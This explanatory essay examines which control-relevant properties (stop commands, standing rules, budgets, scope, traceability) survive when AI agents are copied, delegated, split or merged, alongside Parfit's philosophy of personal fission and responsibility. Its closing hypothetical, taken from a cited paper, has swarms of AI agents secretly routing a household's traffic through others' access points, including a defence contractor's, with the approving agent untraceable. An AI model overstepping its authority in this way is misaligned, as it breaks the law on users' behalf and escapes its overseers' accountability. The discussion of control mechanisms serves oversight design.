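# Identity and the conservation of properties in copied, split and merged AI agents

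## Identity, continuity and conservation

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that gives it text to read, carries out the actions it proposes, and feeds back the results. People can do things to such an agent that they cannot do to an employee or a water pump: run it several times at once, let it hand work to helper agents, divide it into agents that carry on separately, or combine it with another agent. Afterwards someone is likely to ask which result is "the same agent", a kind of question philosophers have long studied under the heading of identity. For practical purposes, whoever is responsible for the agent also needs to know which of the properties that make it controllable still hold, in which of the resulting agents, and in what amount.

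Suppose a small firm has a purchasing agent with a rule never to send customer data outside the company, a budget of $1,000, and a stop command that the office manager can type at any time. Before a busy week, the manager copies the agent so that four are running. Even if everyone agrees that the process running since last month is the original, the manager does not know whether the other three have the rule, which may have been in a conversation that was not copied. The manager also does not know whether the firm could now lose $1,000 or $4,000, or whether "stop" will halt all four agents or only the one in whose window it is typed. If the manager had checked the rule, the budget and the stop command in all four, the manager's control over them would be no weaker even if nobody could remember which process came first.

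### Identity and continuity

The word "same" covers two relations. Two neighbours who drive the same car usually own two cars of one model. These cars are qualitatively the same, meaning that they share properties. Qualitative sameness comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* notes that two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane do. When two sisters have the same father, "same" means numerical identity, the all-or-nothing relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else.

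Numerical identity and qualitative identity can each hold without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* uses the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another but is still the same poker. Four fresh copies of an agent can match in every stored byte and still be four separate copies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* sets out two postulates for numerical identity. The first is that everything is identical to itself (x = x). The second, Leibniz's Law, is that if x = y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. It follows that identity is symmetric (if A = B, then B = A) and transitive (if A = B and B = C, then A = C). Transitivity holds because if A = B, then it is true of B that A is identical to it, and if B = C, then by Leibniz's Law the same is true of C.

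Let A be the purchasing agent before copying, and let B and C be two of the agents that run afterwards. B and C are distinct, because the manager can halt B while C goes on working. Suppose A = B and A = C. Then B = A by symmetry, so B = C by transitivity, which is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* states the principle: "One thing cannot be numerically identical with two different things." The same steps show that a merged agent cannot be identical to both of the agents it came from.

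So A is B, or A is C, or A is neither. When the copies match exactly, nothing in their contents favours one over the other, though a convention might, such as choosing the process that never stopped running. Derek Parfit considered a person who divides in two and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

One natural answer is that B and C are the same program but different processes. The philosopher Peter Geach went further and held that "the same" always means the same something, such as the same program or the same process. Neither view helps the office manager much. Counting programs gives one agent, which may have $4,000 to spend, while counting processes gives four, any number of which may lack the rule. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that counting is awkward in law too, because some instances exist only for one small task and copies are easy to make.

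Continuity is a looser relation than identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with a student who pays a library fine, becomes a lawyer who remembers paying it, and later, as an old woman, remembers her law career but not the fine. The old woman is still connected to the student through a chain of overlapping memories. Psychological continuity is a chain of this kind, in which later mental states depend causally on earlier ones. In an AI agent, the links are made by copying, updating and summarising earlier notes and settings. The chain can branch, so there is no contradiction in saying that all four purchasing agents are continuous with the one that ran before.

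Some authors doubt that language model agents have even this much unity. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) use "continuity" to mean that an agent holds together within one run and "persistence" to mean that it does so across separate runs. They argue that neither is assured, because the underlying model keeps no record between calls, its answers vary from one try to the next, and small changes of wording can shift its behaviour substantially. They want developers to measure how far agents meet such conditions before, during and after deployment. The pass mark is obvious when testing whether an agent still refuses to mail customer data, but somebody has to choose one when testing whether it is still the same agent.

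### Conservation

An operation O conserves a property F if F held in the predecessors P before the operation and still holds, within a tolerance t, in the successors S after it. A claim of conservation has to specify all five terms. For the purchasing agent, O is copying, F is halting on command, P is the agent as it was on Monday morning, S is the set of four running processes, and t might be five seconds. "Identity as conservation" is not the name of an established doctrine, though engineers already use "conservation" more narrowly, for budgets and permissions.

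The tolerance is there because language models are partly random. An unchanged agent may answer the same request differently the second time, so a tolerance tighter than this natural variation would fail an agent that hadn't changed. For some properties, such as never leaking a customer file, the right tolerance is still zero.

Tolerances also accumulate. Suppose an agent refuses 98 of 100 improper requests, and each new copy passes inspection if it refuses at most two fewer than the agent it was copied from. After ten rounds of copying, refusals could be down to 78. Unlike identity, conservation within a tolerance is not transitive, so an inspector has to compare each new copy with the original agent as well as with its immediate predecessor.

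Conservation is also separate from continuity. Two firms can independently build agents that refuse to disclose customer data. The agents share a property, but neither descends from the other and no operation conserved it. A descendant can also lose a property its ancestor had. The old woman, for example, lost the memory of the fine, although an unbroken causal chain connected her to the student.

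If a copy arrives without the rule and the manager retypes the rule, it holds again, but it came from the manager rather than the earlier agent. For purposes of control, this intermediate case counts as conservation, as long as the operation is described as copying plus retyping, not copying alone.

### The parts of an agent and the four operations

Whether an operation conserves a property depends largely on which part of the agent holds it. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. The context is the text the model processes at a given step. Stored memory consists of notes and records kept outside the model, which have no effect until they are loaded. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, a privacy rule in the memory store is active in a decision only if a retrieval step has brought it into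 context.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, includes in it everything fixed except the weights, such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the code that routes the model's requests to its tools. The harness also determines what the model sees at each step and therefore, according to *Phronix* (2026), what the agent can do at that step. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside services accept.

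Authors disagree about which of these parts make up the agent. *SIA* includes the model, but Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat the model, the harness and the host machine as replaceable. On their account, the lasting agent consists of an identity record, a memory and a versioned body of code, prompts and policies. They moved one working agent to a new host, from Codex to Claude, and to a different chat service, and it kept its identity record, memory, code version and task numbers. They add that this does not establish equivalent behaviour. An agent can therefore count as the same under their definition but behave differently, so a firm that cares about behaviour has to check it separately.

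Four operations are common with such agents. Copying starts new instances from an agent's stored state, and the original may keep running. In delegation, an agent gives part of its work to another agent and either waits for the result or carries on. In splitting, an agent ends and two or more successors take over from it. In merging, two or more agents contribute to a single successor. The following describes what usually happens to the parts of an agent in these operations, though designers can arrange things differently.

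| Part | Copying | Delegation | Splitting | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Same | Same model or another | Same | One parent's model, or a combination |
| Context | Full history, or none if the copy starts from files alone | A task message | Full history or a share of it | A selection from both histories |
| Stored memory | A duplicate that then diverges | Absent unless passed on | A duplicate or a share | Both stores, contradictions included |
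| Scaffold | Same | Often other instructions and fewer tools | Same at first | One parent's, or a new one |
| Credentials | Duplicate keys that still work | Whatever the delegator or host supplies | Duplicate keys unless someone reissues them | Both sets unless someone revokes one |

The word "fork" can cover more than one of these categories. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fork is a copy that does delegated work. It starts with its parent's whole conversation, system prompt, tools and model, and later reports back. An ordinary helper, or subagent, starts almost from scratch. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, it gets its own system prompt, a task message from the parent, tool definitions, and usually the project's instruction file. It does not get the parent's conversation, the parent's system prompt, or the main conversation's automatic memory.

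A fork therefore receives any rule the user typed into the conversation, but an ordinary subagent receives it only if someone repeats it. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule the subagent must follow, and reasons that most rules don't need restating because the main agent still has the project instructions when it reads the subagent's results. That reasoning works for a rule about the finished answer, but not for a ban on sending data out, which a subagent could break before it reports. A more reliable option is to put the ban in a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it. Hooks in the session's settings also run inside subagents.

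The same ban could be in any of the five parts. It could be a reluctance trained into the weights, a line in the context, a note in memory, a hook in the scaffold, or a restriction that lets the mail account reach only internal addresses. An agent with the ban in all five parts would look the same day to day as an agent with it in only one, and the difference would show only when somebody delegates a task.

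### Per-copy properties and shared totals

Suppose the purchasing agent was copied perfectly. Each of the four agents has the rule about customer data, as the firm wants. But each also has a $1,000 budget, so the firm's exposure is now $4,000, which it does not want.

The rule is a per-copy property, one that every successor should have in full. The budget is a shared total, a quantity that must not grow when agents multiply. Both labels are working terms rather than established ones. An operation conserves a per-copy property F if F holds in every successor. It conserves a shared total b if the successors' budgets add up to no more than what the predecessor had left:

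b(s₁) + b(s₂) + … + b(sₙ) ≤ b(p) − amount already spent

If the predecessor goes on running, it counts among the successors. Four agents with $250 each satisfy the condition.

Copying an agent can lose properties that each copy should have, such as rules, and can duplicate totals that the copies should share, such as a budget. More accurate copying prevents only the loss, because an exact copy keeps the full budget along with every rule. The budget therefore has to be divided among the copies or kept in an account outside them.

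The closest published parallel to this distinction concerns permissions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two helpers that can each hold the same narrow scope of action, though only one may spend the last unit of budget. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. A checker that looks at each successor separately approves both, and together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang's remedy retires the predecessor and activates the successors in one step, with combined budgets no larger than what the predecessor had left. They write, "Forking creates principals, not authority", where a principal is an agent with its own standing in the permission system.

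Overspending of this sort happens in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents running over budget, from 21 open-source projects. Of the 110 entries in its wider catalogue, 11 concern delegation to several agents at once. Khan chose projects partly because they showed such failures, so the figures don't measure how common they are. In an experiment on the delegation pattern, a carelessly written program overspent in all 30 runs, while three careful versions never did. One of these was written in a programming language in which a program can move a budget to a helper but won't compile if it copies one. An ordinary counter with a proper lock did equally well, but the stricter language also protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

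An agent can overspend even if the budget is divided correctly at the start. *Agent Contracts* (2026) imposes what it calls a conservation law, under which the budgets an agent hands out may not exceed its own, and reports no violation in 50 trials. Although the allocations in one of those trials obeyed the law, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) used 56,000 before the system halted it.

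Lost messages cause a subtler failure, which Zhu and Wang trace in their paper on delegation. A coordinator with authority for two payments gives one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply goes missing, so the controller assumes that A has died and refunds its unit. B spends the refund, and then A's payment goes through after all. Three payments have drawn on authority for two. Their ledger therefore keeps an uncertain payment on the books until there is proof of what happened, and requires at every moment that

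available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Nothing in the agent itself makes a quantity a shared total. The principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for, might be content for each of four copies to have $1,000, in which case the total was always $4,000. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates one copied skill under three sets of economic rules. Under the first, the copy is a new supplier with its own duties and earnings. Under the second, it is a temporary executor that has no account and does not count as a participant. Under the third, it is a successor that takes on its source's standing commitment but not its money, and if the whole line of copies owes one task, any copy that performs it fulfils the obligation for all. The technical record of the work is identical in all three cases, so somebody has to decide what the copy inherits,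 preferably before making it.

Some hazards fit neither label. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, one successor keeps permission to read sensitive data and its sibling keeps permission to send messages outside. Each is within its limits, and no total has grown. But together they can send sensitive data outside, which nobody authorised, so a check of the group has to cover forbidden combinations of permissions as well as each agent's limits and the group's totals.

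### The control-relevant properties

A property of an agent is control-relevant if it affects whether people can direct, limit or stop the agent, or hold it to account. Six such properties cover most of what an operator needs to know.

- Response to stop orders. Every successor should halt when told to, and the order has to reach every successor. These can come apart: in Claude Code one key stops a selected subagent, while Anthropic assigns a different key combination to killing all those running in the background. A stop should also last. A subagent that the user stops does not restart when the main agent sends it a message, whereas one that the main agent stopped does. In *L3M* (2026), a design for self-extending agents, retiring an agent retires all its descendants as well.
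- Standing rules, such as the ban on disclosing customer data. These are per-copy properties.
- Scope of authority, meaning the systems, data and actions open to the agent. No successor's scope should be wider than its predecessor's. A fork in *L3M*, for instance, inherits its source's history under a grant no wider than the source's.
- Budget, whether in money, computing time or number of actions. This is normally a shared total. So is voting weight: if a payment needs two approvals, two copies of one agent should not supply both.
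- Traceability to a principal. Every successor needs a link to the person or organisation it acts for. It also needs an identifier of its own, fine enough to tell apart otherwise identical instances, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Exact copying keeps the link and spoils the identifier, because all four agents now sign their work with one name.
- Behavioural dispositions, such as caution with unfamiliar suppliers or candour about mistakes. These are tendencies, so they need repeated tests and a tolerance. They are also a separate matter from security credentials, a line that *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) draws in its own tests of whether agents stay in character. An agent with the right key may behave quite unlike its predecessor, and an impostor may behave just like it.

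Even if all six survived an operation, that would not settle whether a conscious subject survived it, or whether there was one to begin with. Each concerns behaviour, permissions or records, and people who agree on all of those can still disagree about the subject. Philosophers disagree about this in the human case. If a machine moved the entire mental contents of one brain into another, the person who woke up would have all the old memories and habits, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even supporters of psychological continuity disagree about whether the original person would have moved with them. Zhao and Zhao therefore use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about consciousness or personhood. An operator can verify that all four purchasing agents obey the stop command without deciding whether any of them is conscious.

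## A person who divides in two

The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that someone about to divide in two would lose his identity, but almost nothing he has reason to care about. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) takes the case from David Wiggins, who had imagined such an operation in 1967, and *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses it at greater length.

### The operation

A man is one of three identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body, and two people wake up, Lefty and Righty. Each has the man's character, seems to remember his life, and believes he is that man.

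Parfit assumes that each half of the brain can do what the whole did, and that surgeons can divide the lower brain, though he thinks dividing it will probably never be possible. He still considers the case a fair test, because the part most likely to be impossible in principle has already happened. Surgeons treating epilepsy have cut the connection between the brain's hemispheres, and on his reading the patients then had two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other.

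The argument has nine steps.

1. The man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived with only one working hemisphere.
3. So the man would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the rest.
4. When both halves go to new bodies, the man's relation to Lefty is, in itself, the same as his relation to the one survivor in step 3. So is his relation to Righty.
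5. Lefty and Righty are two people, so the man is not identical to both.
6. Nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.
7. So he is identical to neither.
8. But his relation to each contains everything that would have amounted to survival in step 3.
9. So what matters in survival is that relation, and identity matters little apart from it.

Step 2 is a medical fact. Surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Step 5 has drawn more inventive objections. One is that Lefty and Righty are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't dismiss this. He describes an exam candidate who can disconnect his hemispheres at will, work on two calculations at once, then reunite his mind and write up the better one. We naturally count one candidate, because he has one body and his mind is soon reunited. But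 Lefty and Righty could live far apart for decades, then meet as strangers and play tennis. If we insisted that they were one person playing against himself, the word "person" would have little use.

Another suggestion is that the two together make up the original man, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. If they fight a duel and one dies, it is unclear whether to call the death murder, suicide or both, or how many people are left.

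Parfit thinks step 7 is the best description, though he doesn't believe it reports a discovery. In 1881 the French Socialist Party split, and a historian could know everything that happened without deciding whether the old party ended or lived on as one of the new ones. Parfit thinks the question "Will the man be Lefty, Righty or neither?" is empty in the same way. All the answers describe the same outcome, which is already fully known.

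### From lost identity to what matters

The controversial part is the move from step 7 to step 9. Parfit writes personal identity as a sum:

PI = R + U

R is a relation of psychological links, which the next part defines. U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the man and only one later person. Division removes U, but R still holds between the man and each of the two resulting people. So if division were nearly as bad as death, nearly all the value of ordinary survival would have to come from U. But U is only the absence of a second such person. Parfit compares someone who dreads division to someone who thinks that taking a drug that would double his years of life would be death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side.

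If identity is what matters, the man should bribe the surgeon to destroy half of his brain, because he would then be identical to whoever woke up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no evident reason to want this, and suggests that most of us would rather have both halves preserved.

The argument assumes that the importance of the man's relation to Lefty depends only on what that relation is like in itself. The value of many things also depends on what else exists. A world record is worth less once somebody equals it, and a sole heir loses part of the inheritance if a sibling turns up. Parfit concedes part of the point. If the man's great wish was to write a certain book, Lefty and Righty will both want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loves can't give each of them her undivided attention. But if he wanted to be both a novelist and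 a philosopher, they could take one career each. Parfit concludes that U makes a small difference, which might go either way. That seems about right. The losses are real, but an ordinary survivor can suffer them too, for instance when a rival finishes the book first, and we wouldn't regard them as equivalent to death.

The step has two further limits. First, it requires what Parfit calls reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time consists in more particular facts, such as facts about brains and psychological links. If identity is something beyond those facts, Lefty might lack it and the man might have good reason to mind. Second, the step leaves open which relation matters. Parfit (1993) pointed out that the division argument neither requires nor supports his claim that R matters whatever its cause. According to Peter Unger, what matters is the continued existence of enough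 of one's brain to support minimal psychological functioning. Lefty and Righty each have that much of the man's brain, so on Unger's view too he could keep what matters in both.

### Relation R

John Locke held that memory makes a person the same over time. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid answered with a story about an officer. The library fine in the previous section is a modern version of it. The officer was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. As a young man he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the young officer, and the young officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Identity is transitive, so the test must be wrong.

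The usual repair is to accept a chain of overlapping memories, which connects the general to the boy through the young officer. Being linked by such a chain is a transitive relation, because joining two chains end to end makes a longer one.

Parfit defines relation R through psychological connections that include more than memory. A direct connection holds between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. *Connectedness* means that such connections hold, and it comes in degrees because there can be anywhere from one to many thousands of them. It is *strong* if a person has, from one day to the next, at least half as many direct connections as almost everybody has in real life. *Continuity* means that there are overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Relation R is connectedness,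 continuity or both, with the right kind of cause.

With a threshold of one half, continuity could hold throughout ten days in which only half of the remaining links survived each day, although about one in a thousand would be left at the end. This helps to explain why Parfit gives connectedness more weight. In *Personal Identity* he imagines beings that reproduce by dividing, as amoebas do. The first of them is as close to its immediate offspring as a person is to himself tomorrow, but no closer to its remote descendants than a person is to his great-great-grandson, even though the chain is unbroken. Fusion also suggests that survival has degrees. If a man who hates red hair and votes Labour merges with one who loves it and votes Conservative, the result may be a floating voter with no opinion about hair, and neither "he survived" nor "he died" describes this very well.

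Bishop Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, thought that every account of this kind was circular. A person can remember only his own experiences, so calling something a memory presupposes the identity that memory was meant to explain. Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory, which he borrows from Sydney Shoemaker. It requires that someone had the experience and that the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right way, but the person who has the memory need not be the person who had the experience.

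In *Reasons and Persons*, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, then seems to remember lightning forking over Venice and striking both a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers seeing this and has kept a newspaper report of it, so Jane can reasonably conclude that she quasi-remembers what he saw. If such a case makes sense, the memory links that make up psychological continuity need not presuppose personal identity.

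The remaining question is what kind of cause is required. Suppose a climber is knocked out in a fall, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but it isn't a memory of the shout, because it came from the companion's report. Parfit distinguishes three standards. The *narrow* one requires the normal cause, which for people involves the continued existence of the brain. The *wide* one accepts any reliable cause, and the *widest* accepts any cause. The choice of standard matters when a machine scans a person, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. By the narrow standard the replica is someone else. If the machine usually failed and happened to work once, only the widest standard would count the replica as the traveller.

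Parfit thinks that what matters in survival can have any cause. He draws a partial analogy with artificial eyes, which would give a blind person something just as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that. But people want their eyes mainly for what they deliver, and his opponents dispute that survival is like that. Thomas Nagel held that a replica of him would not be him, and that its survival would not be as good as his own. John Perry took a position in between. He denied that the replica is the original person but, according to Parfit's *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, agreed that being replicated is as good as surviving. The division case avoids this dispute because Lefty and Righty each have half of the original brain.

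### Two people all along

The American philosopher David Lewis hoped to accept that R is what matters without giving up the common-sense view that identity is what matters. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages spread out in time. On this view there were two people before the operation, C₁ and C₂, who shared all of their stages up to that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to two roads that run together and then fork. The man who seemed to divide was two people all along, so nobody lost his identity. For Lewis, R holds between two stages exactly when they belong to the same person, so R and identity could both be what matters.

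Parfit replies that this gives C₁ the wrong person's future. If C₁ dies soon after the operation and C₂ lives for many years, the shared stage before the operation has R to C₂'s later stages. If R is what matters in C₁'s survival, then C₁ has it. But C₁ is dead by then, so those later stages are not stages of C₁, and R holds without identity. Parfit also objects that Lewis has to count what looks like one ordinary man as two because of something that will happen later, which is like claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

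Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that C₁ could not have wanted his own survival in particular. Before the operation C₁ and C₂ share one brain, so they can't have different wishes. If they know what is coming, the closest they can get to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural one, either the weak wish "let at least one of us survive" or the strong wish "let all of us survive". C₂'s long life satisfies the weak wish but not the strong one. Since C₂ shares the strong wish, treating it as the relevant one would mean that he too lacks what matters in survival, which would be an odd thing to say of someone who lives on for years. Lewis therefore takes the weak wish to be the relevant one, and it amounts to a desire for R.

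This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it concedes a lot. Lewis grants that if C₁ simply wished that he himself would live, nothing would satisfy that wish. On his account, C₁ can die young and still have what matters because another person lives, which is close to Parfit's original view.

### Survival that depends on someone else

A simpler response keeps psychological continuity as the test of identity and adds that it must not branch. A later person is the man if he is continuous with the man and nobody else is. Lefty and Righty both fail this test, so neither is the man and no contradiction arises.

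The complaint is that this makes a person's survival depend on other people. In Parfit's example, surgeons have put half of a man's brain into his brother Jack's body, and a hospital porter is carrying the other half to his brother Bill. On this view, the man survives in Jack's body if the porter drops the second half, but does not survive if the second transplant works, even though nothing about the person in Jack's body differs between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if copying a brain's state counts as continuity, then copying someone's brain would kill him without touching him.

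The English philosopher Bernard Williams turned the complaint into two requirements. Whether a later person is the man should depend only on the relation between the two, and it should not depend on a trivial fact. Parfit argues that no plausible test of identity meets both. A test could require the later person to have more than half of the man's brain, which two people can't both have, but then the man's survival could depend on a few cells. Parfit applies the requirements to what matters instead of to identity. The man's relation to the person in Jack's body contains what matters whether or not the porter trips.

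Other philosophers, including Robert Nozick in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), deny that the first requirement holds of identity. On Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew causally out of the earlier thing, is close enough to it, and is closer to it than any rival. His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose that three of its twenty members keep meeting in Istanbul, hear that the others are dead, and believe that they are now the Vienna Circle in exile. Then they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America all along. On Nozick's view, the American group is the Circle and the Istanbul group is an offshoot, although nothing about the meetings in Istanbul has changed.

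The theory gives the same result as the non-branching condition for Lefty and Righty, because they tie and so neither is the man. The results differ when the split is unequal. If Lefty inherits nearly all of the man's memories and Righty only a few, the man is Lefty on this theory. This is more natural, but it leaves the theory open to an objection from Williams's second requirement, since near a tie one extra memory could decide who the man is. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, also came to defend the view that identity can depend on outside facts. Whether someone is an only child depends on whether siblings exist, and he saw no reason why identity could not be similar. If he is right, the hospital story is a weaker objection to the non-branching condition than it seems. It is also harder to see why anyone should care so much about identity if a porter's clumsiness could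 confer it.

### Animals and further facts

Animalists reject step 1. They hold that each of us is a biological organism, and that an organism does not follow its brain into another body any more than it follows its liver. If surgeons move the man's brain, he stays behind without it or dies there, and his brother's body gets a new organ. On this view, neither Lefty nor Righty is him, so we do not have to choose between them.

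The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the animalists' main argument. The organism in the reader's chair seems to be conscious and to be reading this sentence. If the reader is something else, which would go wherever its psychology went, then two thinkers are sitting there, and neither can tell which one it is. Animalism implies that a person whose whole brain is transplanted doesn't go with it, which most people find hard to accept. Animalists reply with the case of a patient with a fatal tumour who receives a donor's healthy brain and loses all of his own memories and plans. It isn't obvious that he has failed to survive.

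Rejecting step 1 isn't enough to defend the importance of identity, though. On the animalist's account, someone who wakes from a single transplant with the man's memories, plans and affections is not him, yet that person seems to have much of what the man wanted from survival. So what matters in survival may not require identity, even in a case without division.

The remaining rival view is that identity is a further fact, beyond any facts about brains or psychology. The best-known version is that a person has a soul, which might go with Lefty, with Righty or with neither. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whom Parfit quotes, thought it clear that "Will I be Lefty?" must have a definite answer, even if every ordinary test of identity failed. Trenton Merricks defends a related view, that psychological and physical continuity are only evidence of survival and no informative set of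 conditions guarantees it. If there is a further fact, identity could matter as much as most people think it does.

Parfit replies that nobody could ever find out. Lefty and Righty would each be convinced, for equally good reasons, that he was the man. Memories might even pass from one soul to another without anybody noticing. Parfit says we have no more reason to believe in souls than in water nymphs, although good evidence of reincarnation might have given us a reason. He does not claim that souls cannot exist just because we cannot detect them. His argument is stronger against souls than against Merricks, who need not posit any extra object. But even if Chisholm was right, his definite answer would not help a judge or an insurer who had to deal with Lefty and Righty.

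### Responsibility, anticipation and compensation

Locke tied identity to accountability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, he thought it just to hold someone accountable only for the actions of a self to whom his present consciousness extends. Many people still believe that people can be responsible only for what they themselves did. Suppose the man robbed a bank in the week before the operation. If he is neither Lefty nor Righty, that belief implies that neither of them is responsible for the robbery, although both remember planning it and still want the money. Wiggins thought this absurd and wrote, in a remark that Parfit repeats, that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission".

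David Shoemaker, an American philosopher, argues in "Responsibility Without Identity" (2012) that, contrary to common belief, a person can be responsible for an action without being numerically identical to whoever performed it. On his account, responsibility requires that the action be the person's own. Two people can own the same action, even though they cannot both be identical to the person who performed it. Lefty and Righty can both own the robbery, because both have inherited the greed and the plan behind it. Sebo (2015) similarly argues in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* that several features of our ordinary practices already allow people to be responsible for actions they did not perform, and that responsibility could therefore outlast the agent even if agents existed for only a few seconds.

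One objection is that a person is responsible for someone else's act only because of something he did himself. A gang leader is responsible for a robbery his gang commits because he ordered it. Lefty did nothing before he woke up, so no act of his own could make him guilty. A defender of Shoemaker can reply that a plan a person still holds and endorses connects him to the deed at least as closely as an order does.

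A stronger objection comes from the view that Lefty and Righty shared stages before the operation. In an early version of this view, Perry (1972) says that the two resulting people did everything they seem to remember doing. Both of them therefore robbed the bank, and the common belief survives. Someone who believes in a further fact can also keep the belief by holding that one of the two is the robber, though no court could find out which. So division refutes the common belief only for those who already accept that the man is neither of the people who wake up.

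Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, extends the question to compensation and concern for one's own future, and warns against assuming that all such concerns bear the same relation to identity. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, objects that Shoemaker and the animalist Eric Olson, as he reads them, separate identity from ethics. He argues that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications. That could be true even if the implications differ from one concern to the next, as they seem to when a person divides.

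Anticipating two incompatible experiences is much harder than accepting that two people share the blame for one robbery. If the man learns before the operation that Lefty will wake in agony and Righty will feel fine, then on Parfit's view he has as much reason to dread Lefty's pain as he would before an ordinary painful operation. But dreading a pain involves imagining it from the inside, and although the man can imagine Lefty's agony and Righty's comfort in turn, nobody will feel them together.

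Concern for one's future may also vary with connectedness. Parfit argues that a person who cares less about his old age, because few of his present hopes and loves will last into it, need not be irrational. John Rawls had criticised people who care less about later times merely because they are later, arguing that every moment is equally part of one life. Parfit replies that this person's concern declines as R weakens, and that if R is what matters, the unity of the life is irrelevant.

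To compensate for a loss, we need a record of who bore it. Shoemaker's *Utilitarianism and Personal Identity* (1999) makes this point about ethical theories that balance burdens against later benefits, which must ensure that the benefits go to the people who bore the burdens. Suppose a bus crushed the man's leg a year before the operation, and the bus company owes him $20,000. Lefty and Righty both have sound legs, and there was only one injury, so it is hard to see why the company should now pay $40,000. But if the crash also left the man with nightmares, Lefty and Righty both have them, and each has some claim of his own.

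Compensation does not always follow R either. If the crash had wiped out the man's memory and character, the company would still owe the money to the human being in the hospital bed. If he had died, it might owe the money to his widow, who is neither identical to him nor psychologically continuous with him.

In the previous section's terms, the guilt looks like a per-copy property and the $20,000 like a shared total. Punishment is harder to classify. Parfit asks whether, if the robber's sentence is twenty years, Lefty and Righty should each serve twenty or only ten. If the crime calls for a fixed total of punishment, ten years each would be enough. If punishment should match the guilt of the person serving it, each should serve twenty, because each is as guilty as the original man was. Halving the sentence would also give future robbers a reason to have themselves divided.

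## One model running as many copies

An AI agent can start copies of itself in seconds, but lawmakers have not decided who is responsible for what the copies do. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a case set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from Claude, the assistant on her phone, to speed up her internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service running on another company's model, GPT-7. Small, cheap Qwen agents probe the router and nearby access points, while Alexa, which runs the household's devices, coordinates. Twenty minutes later Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better, and the householder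 doesn't ask for details.

Three months later two FBI agents knock on the door. Her network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which they say is a felony. Claude investigates and finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, an outside network-mapping service, and passed data back to the Claude and GPT-7 agents, which worked out new settings together. An AI using the name of a particular build of Claude approved one of the proposed routes. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwen agents stopped existing months ago.

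### Candidate units

The Claude on the phone and its seventeen copies all run on the same weights, so one answer is that there was a single Claude. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He describes what a user talks to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss it without first deciding whether it has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give his three reasons for thinking the quasi-agent is not the model. A model is a mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. The answer has a further drawback for the FBI, because the same model is also running for every other customer.

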